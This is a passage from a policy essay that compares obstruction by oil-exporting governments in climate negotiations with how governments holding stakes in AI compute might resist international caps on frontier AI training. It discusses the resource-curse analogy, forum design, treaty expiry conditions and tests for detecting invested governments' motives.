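That loss is three times the price of the whole $50 billion fleet. Only part of it would fall on the treasury, and nobody knows whether the extra growth would come from frontier models or from wider use of existing ones, which a cap would allow. A government that owned no chips would expect the same loss, so if growth is the main worry, public ownership explains little about which governments resist a cap.

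Shares in AI laboratories resemble oil reserves more than chips do. Much of a laboratory's valuation depends on models it hasn't built yet, so a cap on training would cut the value of its shares even if every data centre stayed full. Abu Dhabi, through its investment company MGX, owns data centres as well as shares in OpenAI and Anthropic, and the shares probably give it a stronger reason to oppose a training cap.

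The rivalry between governments over AI has no close parallel in oil. When the United States voted against the UN's AI panel, its representative, Lauren Lovelace, said that "AI governance is not a matter for the UN to dictate", and that as the world leader in AI her country would do all it could to speed up innovation, Inquirer reports. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts the American lead over China at about seven months. A payment could, at least in theory, compensate an exporter for lost oil revenue, but a government that expects AI to decide the next war wouldn't give up its position for money. It might accept a limit that bound its rival equally, as the Soviet Union did with missiles, but it would need good inspections more than money.

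Governments build national supercomputers and language models partly for status, which makes the cheapest agreements harder to reach. A deal that let the United States and China keep the best models would annoy many other governments, even if it increased what they earned from their own chips.

### The intelligence curse

Most public stakes in AI are too small today to matter to a government's budget. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that this will change if AI replaces most human work, and that governments relying on AI income would then resemble petrostates. They start from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with diversified economies. A government funded by oil doesn't need its citizens' taxes, so it has less reason to educate or listen to them. The same would be true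 of a government funded by taxes on AI companies if AI systems did the work.

Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and army, while AI might replace them too. Saudi Arabia also has a reason to diversify because oil runs out. A government that relied on AI revenue would have much less reason to develop anything else, since AI doesn't run out.

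The oil precedent suggests watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022, while oil provided about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, though the Saudi share was only 55% in the first half of 2026. For the average OECD government to rely on corporate taxes as much as Norway relies on oil, their share of revenue would have to be 2.6 times as large.

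Drago and Laine write about citizens rather than treaties, but their argument also matters for negotiations, because among oil producers obstruction is more closely associated with dependence on current revenue than with state ownership. A government could become dependent on AI without owning any chips, by taxing private AI companies. The United States, where most of the leading companies are, would be more likely to become dependent this way than any Gulf state. If this has already begun, an agreement gets harder to reach each year that AI income grows.

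There is good reason to doubt that AI income would work like oil income. An oil field stays valuable even if its owner has no new ideas, whereas an AI company has to keep outspending rivals that are trying to make something better or cheaper. If competition eliminates the profits, there is no rent to fund a government. Brightman thinks the big cloud companies already lose money on their AI products and keep spending to defend their other businesses.

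It is also unclear whether a government that depended on income from AI would oppose a cap on training. A cap would save its companies the cost of the next model and make it harder for newcomers to catch up. Depending on how the limit was designed, the government would probably either obstruct the treaty to protect its income or sponsor it for the same reason, as OPEC members do with production quotas.

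Drago and Laine, like most writers on the subject, treat Norway as the exception. They credit the strong democracy and capable bureaucracy it had before it found oil, and cite research finding that countries that were already fairly democratic avoided the political damage that oil did elsewhere. That is mildly encouraging for rich democracies with AI companies.

### Small blockers and large ones

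The Saudi tactics depend on a forum where one delegation can hold up nearly 200 others. Governments could in principle negotiate on AI in the same kind of forum, and Chatham House warns that the UN's consensus process might reduce an AI agreement to the lowest common denominator. But a deal on frontier training needs very few members at first. Scher and colleagues would start with the United States and China, and expect the two to bring in nearly every other country through security guarantees, access to AI infrastructure and, if necessary, sanctions.

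Suppose that Washington and Beijing would each accept a given text with a probability of one half, independently of each other, and that each of 195 other governments would accept it with a probability of 99%. The chance that all 197 accept is:

0.5² × 0.99^195 ≈ 0.25 × 0.14 ≈ 0.035

If only the two leading countries have to agree, the chance of agreement rises from 3.5% to 25%. The probabilities are invented, and governments influence one another, but the arithmetic shows why a small forum helps a lot and still doesn't solve the problem, since it can't leave out either leader. In climate talks, a coalition can go ahead without Saudi Arabia and still reduce demand for oil, but a coalition that limited frontier AI without the United States or China would leave out one of the two countries where most frontier development happens.

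Finke imagines a middle case in which the NATO members and China, 33 governments in all, sign. Under consensus, a government with a moderate stake, or one unhappy about an unrelated issue, could hold up the rest.

Outside negotiations, too, small owners of compute are weaker than oil exporters. Nobody can switch off Saudi Arabia's oil fields from abroad, but a Gulf data centre needs new chips every few years, and the Gulf states need American licences to buy the best ones. If Washington refused those licences for five years, most of the data centre's chips would be out of date and the Gulf government could do little about it. Because chips go out of date quickly, a small owner has less to protect and depends more on its supplier.

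These governments can still use their money to gain influence. An investor in the leading American laboratories can influence the American position without a seat at an international meeting, and a country that hosts an American company's data centres gives that company a reason to argue on that country's behalf. A Gulf government that wanted to resist limits might do better to lobby in Washington than to raise points of order in Geneva, and lobbying would leave much less of a record.

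Some of the negotiating tactics would carry over even to talks between two governments. China could refuse to discuss a training cap unless the United States also discussed its chip export controls, much as Saudi Arabia links emission reporting to compensation. But Washington could lift the controls, and if Beijing then signed, the link would have been ordinary bargaining.

### Loosening a limit after signing

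The climate convention has no end date, whereas most people who propose limits on AI expect to relax them once AI is safer. A government with a stake in AI compute could therefore sign an agreement to limit AI and focus on getting the limits relaxed early.

Finke looked at eight earlier treaties or pairs of treaties, including the Paris Agreement, the Montreal Protocol and several arms control treaties, and found that none contains exact conditions for ending the treaty once it has done its job. An AI agreement would need such conditions, and he expects companies with an economic stake to work hard to meet them, whether or not the danger had passed. Others might work to keep the limits in place after they were no longer needed. A fixed expiry date is easy to check, but developers who expected the agreement to lapse could prepare to rush ahead when it did, and everyone with an interest would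 lobby before the vote on renewal.

Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for going further. Governments could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, because the fastest builder so far completed a frontier data centre in about four months. Most treaties require longer notice; in a sample of 86 international agreements, four months was at the 28th percentile. Saudi Arabia gets its leverage by staying in the talks and objecting, whereas a leading state under Finke's design would get more from threatening to leave, since it could do so within four months.

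### Whether governments could fight over the science

*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) treats the IPCC as a blueprint for assessing AI risks. It may be right that a scientific body is needed, but governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which is why Saudi delegates have had so much influence over them. The UN's new AI panel avoids this problem by publishing without government approval.

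A government that disliked the findings would have to challenge the panel in some other way. The current members' terms end on 11 February 2029, so it could contest the next appointments, as Ukraine did with Russia's nominee in 2026. The panel also had to work out its own procedures. According to the United Nations' account of the appointment meeting, the British representative asked the members to agree on how they would write reports and handle disagreements, and to publish the rules. A vague rule on disagreements would let one member with close ties to an invested government water down a chapter. Governments can also argue later, in the General Assembly, over whether to "welcome" a report or merely "note" it.

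Governments also find it harder to dispute a finding they have approved. No government has accepted anything the AI panel writes, so a delegation can ignore a report without having to explain why.

Disagreement among experts about AI risk would make it easier for a delegation to obstruct negotiations than it was with climate science. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. A delegation could accurately reply that the other 62% put the chance below 10%. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of work that compares AI with nuclear weapons, contrasts this lack of international consensus with the united reaction to the bombing of Hiroshima.

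Governments would probably argue most fiercely over a body with real power. One option Finke discusses is a council of experts whose approval would be enough to loosen the limits. Its verdict would decide how much compute people could use, whereas the IPCC's findings only inform negotiators. Each government with a stake would want its own experts on the council and would argue over the question put to them. Finke notes that governments might disagree with the council about how to weigh unemployment against a loss of control over AI, and that some might refuse to join for that reason.

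### Who suffers, and how soon

Saudi Arabia gains from delay today, and the cost of the extra warming arrives later and mostly elsewhere. By the IPCC's central estimate, 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warm the planet by about 0.45°C. The world emits about 38 billion tonnes a year from fossil fuels and cement, so a full year of those emissions adds:

0.45°C × 38 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.017°C

A year's delay in one agreement adds a small fraction of that. Low-lying and poor countries will bear a large share of the damage, while the exporter gets its revenue now.

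Harm from AI could be distributed quite differently from climate harm. In the worst case that Scher and colleagues describe, developers would lose control of a very capable system and everyone would die, including the owner of the data centre. An owner that believed in this danger would have a selfish reason to accept limits, one that no oil exporter has had. Finke recalls that John F. Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would end in nuclear war at one in three or higher, and thinks a belief of that strength led governments to accept international nuclear inspections.

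Smaller harms from AI look more like the carbon emissions from exported oil, because the income stays at home while the damage happens elsewhere. If a customer abroad uses a rented data centre to break into a hospital's computers in a third country, the owner still collects the rent. A government with a stake in compute could sincerely fear a catastrophe but worry little about lesser harms, and it would probably want a treaty that covered only the catastrophe.

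The speed of change makes it riskier for governments to wait for proof. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), a blog post, argues that most coordination problems get easier with time because the damage becomes visible and the parties deal with one another repeatedly. With human-level AI, it argues, the reward for breaking an agreement is enormous and the consequences may show up too late. That seems right for the worst outcomes but less convincing for cyberattacks or fraud, which people notice quickly and which could frighten governments into acting before anything worse happens.

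*Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) argues that global institutions change substantially only in a crisis, and warns, citing climate change, that clear science isn't enough when the crisis is slow. AI could produce a sudden crisis, in which a delay like the one-year adjournment that Saudi Arabia won in the October 2025 shipping talks would be hard to imagine. But in a quiet period, a year's delay would damage an AI agreement far more than a climate agreement, because better algorithms would considerably weaken a cap on compute in that time.

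### How other writers use the comparison

Writers who favour the climate comparison mostly want to adapt the institutions of climate governance for AI. Route Fifty's *AI is moving fast. Climate policy provides valuable lessons* (2025) praises climate governance for providing a public forum to debate responsibilities, and calls for a similar framework for generative AI. *Towards A Global AI Governance Framework Through Lessons From The Paris Agreement* (2026) proposes combining voluntary commitments with peer accountability, because a binding treaty may be out of reach while national interests differ so much.

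A Paris-style agreement would suit governments with stakes in AI compute. Saudi Arabia signed the Paris Agreement, wrote its own pledge with conditions attached, and kept exporting oil. A government with a large data centre programme could similarly pledge to test its models carefully while building any number of them. Such an agreement wouldn't limit AI development, but it might still be worth having because it would make training runs more transparent than they are now.

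Other writers use the climate talks as a warning. Tech Policy Press' *After Paris* notes that it took 21 COPs to produce the Paris Agreement, whose emission cuts are not binding, and urges governments to start on an AI agreement at the next summit. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also names the Montreal Protocol as a model, because that treaty had clear science, alternative technologies and money for developing countries, but adds that AI moves faster than climate change, involves more varied actors and brings more immediate competition.

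The size of the stakes is also disputed. *Governing the Unprecedented* objects to a study that called AI a "sectoral" risk with "low to medium" economic stakes, arguing that AI systems already carry out cyber-operations and that armed forces already use AI-driven drone swarms. A delegation that wanted to delay an agreement could use the study's labels to support its case.

These arguments are more about cooperation in general than about ownership. Someone who thinks AI is nothing like the climate could still accept that an official who runs a state data centre company will write cautious negotiating instructions, and an admirer of the Paris Agreement might doubt that chips create the same loyalty as oil.

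### What to expect from invested governments

If public stakes in AI compute shape negotiating positions as oil revenue does in the climate talks, governments that hold stakes should behave differently from those that resist limits on AI because of rivalry or ideology.

| Event in the talks | If the public stake drives the position | If rivalry drives the position |
|---|---|---|
| The parties exempt existing chips for five years | Objections ease | Objections stay the same |
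| Someone proposes a freeze on new chips | Governments with full data centres approve, those with plans object | Governments that are behind object |
| Other governments offer compensation | The government argues about the price | The government asks for inspections of its rival |
| An election brings in another party | The position mostly survives | The position depends on the new leaders' view of the rival |

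An exemption for old chips is probably the most useful test of whether a government is objecting because of the chips it owns. The exemption is easy to offer and removes the one loss that owning chips creates. If a government rejects it and keeps objecting, its chips weren't the reason, and a negotiator would learn this early in the talks. The test wouldn't work on a government whose main asset is shares in laboratories, because the exemption doesn't protect those shares.

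Which ministry leads the delegation is another sign of whether ownership affects a government's position. If the officials who own or finance the data centres write the instructions, the Saudi record suggests a steady position and a narrow view of the problem. A science or foreign ministry would hear from more people. But governments choose the ministry to suit what they want, so a delegation led by a state fund might show only that the government had already decided to resist. The case for an effect of ownership would be much stronger if a government moved AI talks from its digital ministry to its investment fund and then hardened its position. This test is weak in the Gulf, because the same few members of the ruling families oversee both.

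The wording of proposals may show the influence of public stakes in AI compute before any vote does. Governments with such stakes would probably prefer texts about the uses and effects of AI to texts about the size of training runs, as the Emirati minister did in Geneva in July 2026. They would probably also ask for studies of what a limit would cost them, the AI equivalent of "response measures" in climate talks, and raise the subject under unrelated agenda items.

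Norway makes a good comparison case because its oil fund could quickly sell its Nvidia shares, so the government can be expected to show little resistance to a training cap. Saudi Arabia can be expected to resist more if Humain builds most of the data centres it has planned, because the kingdom would then have a stake worth defending. Its delegates' behaviour at that point would be a better test of the oil comparison than their behaviour now.
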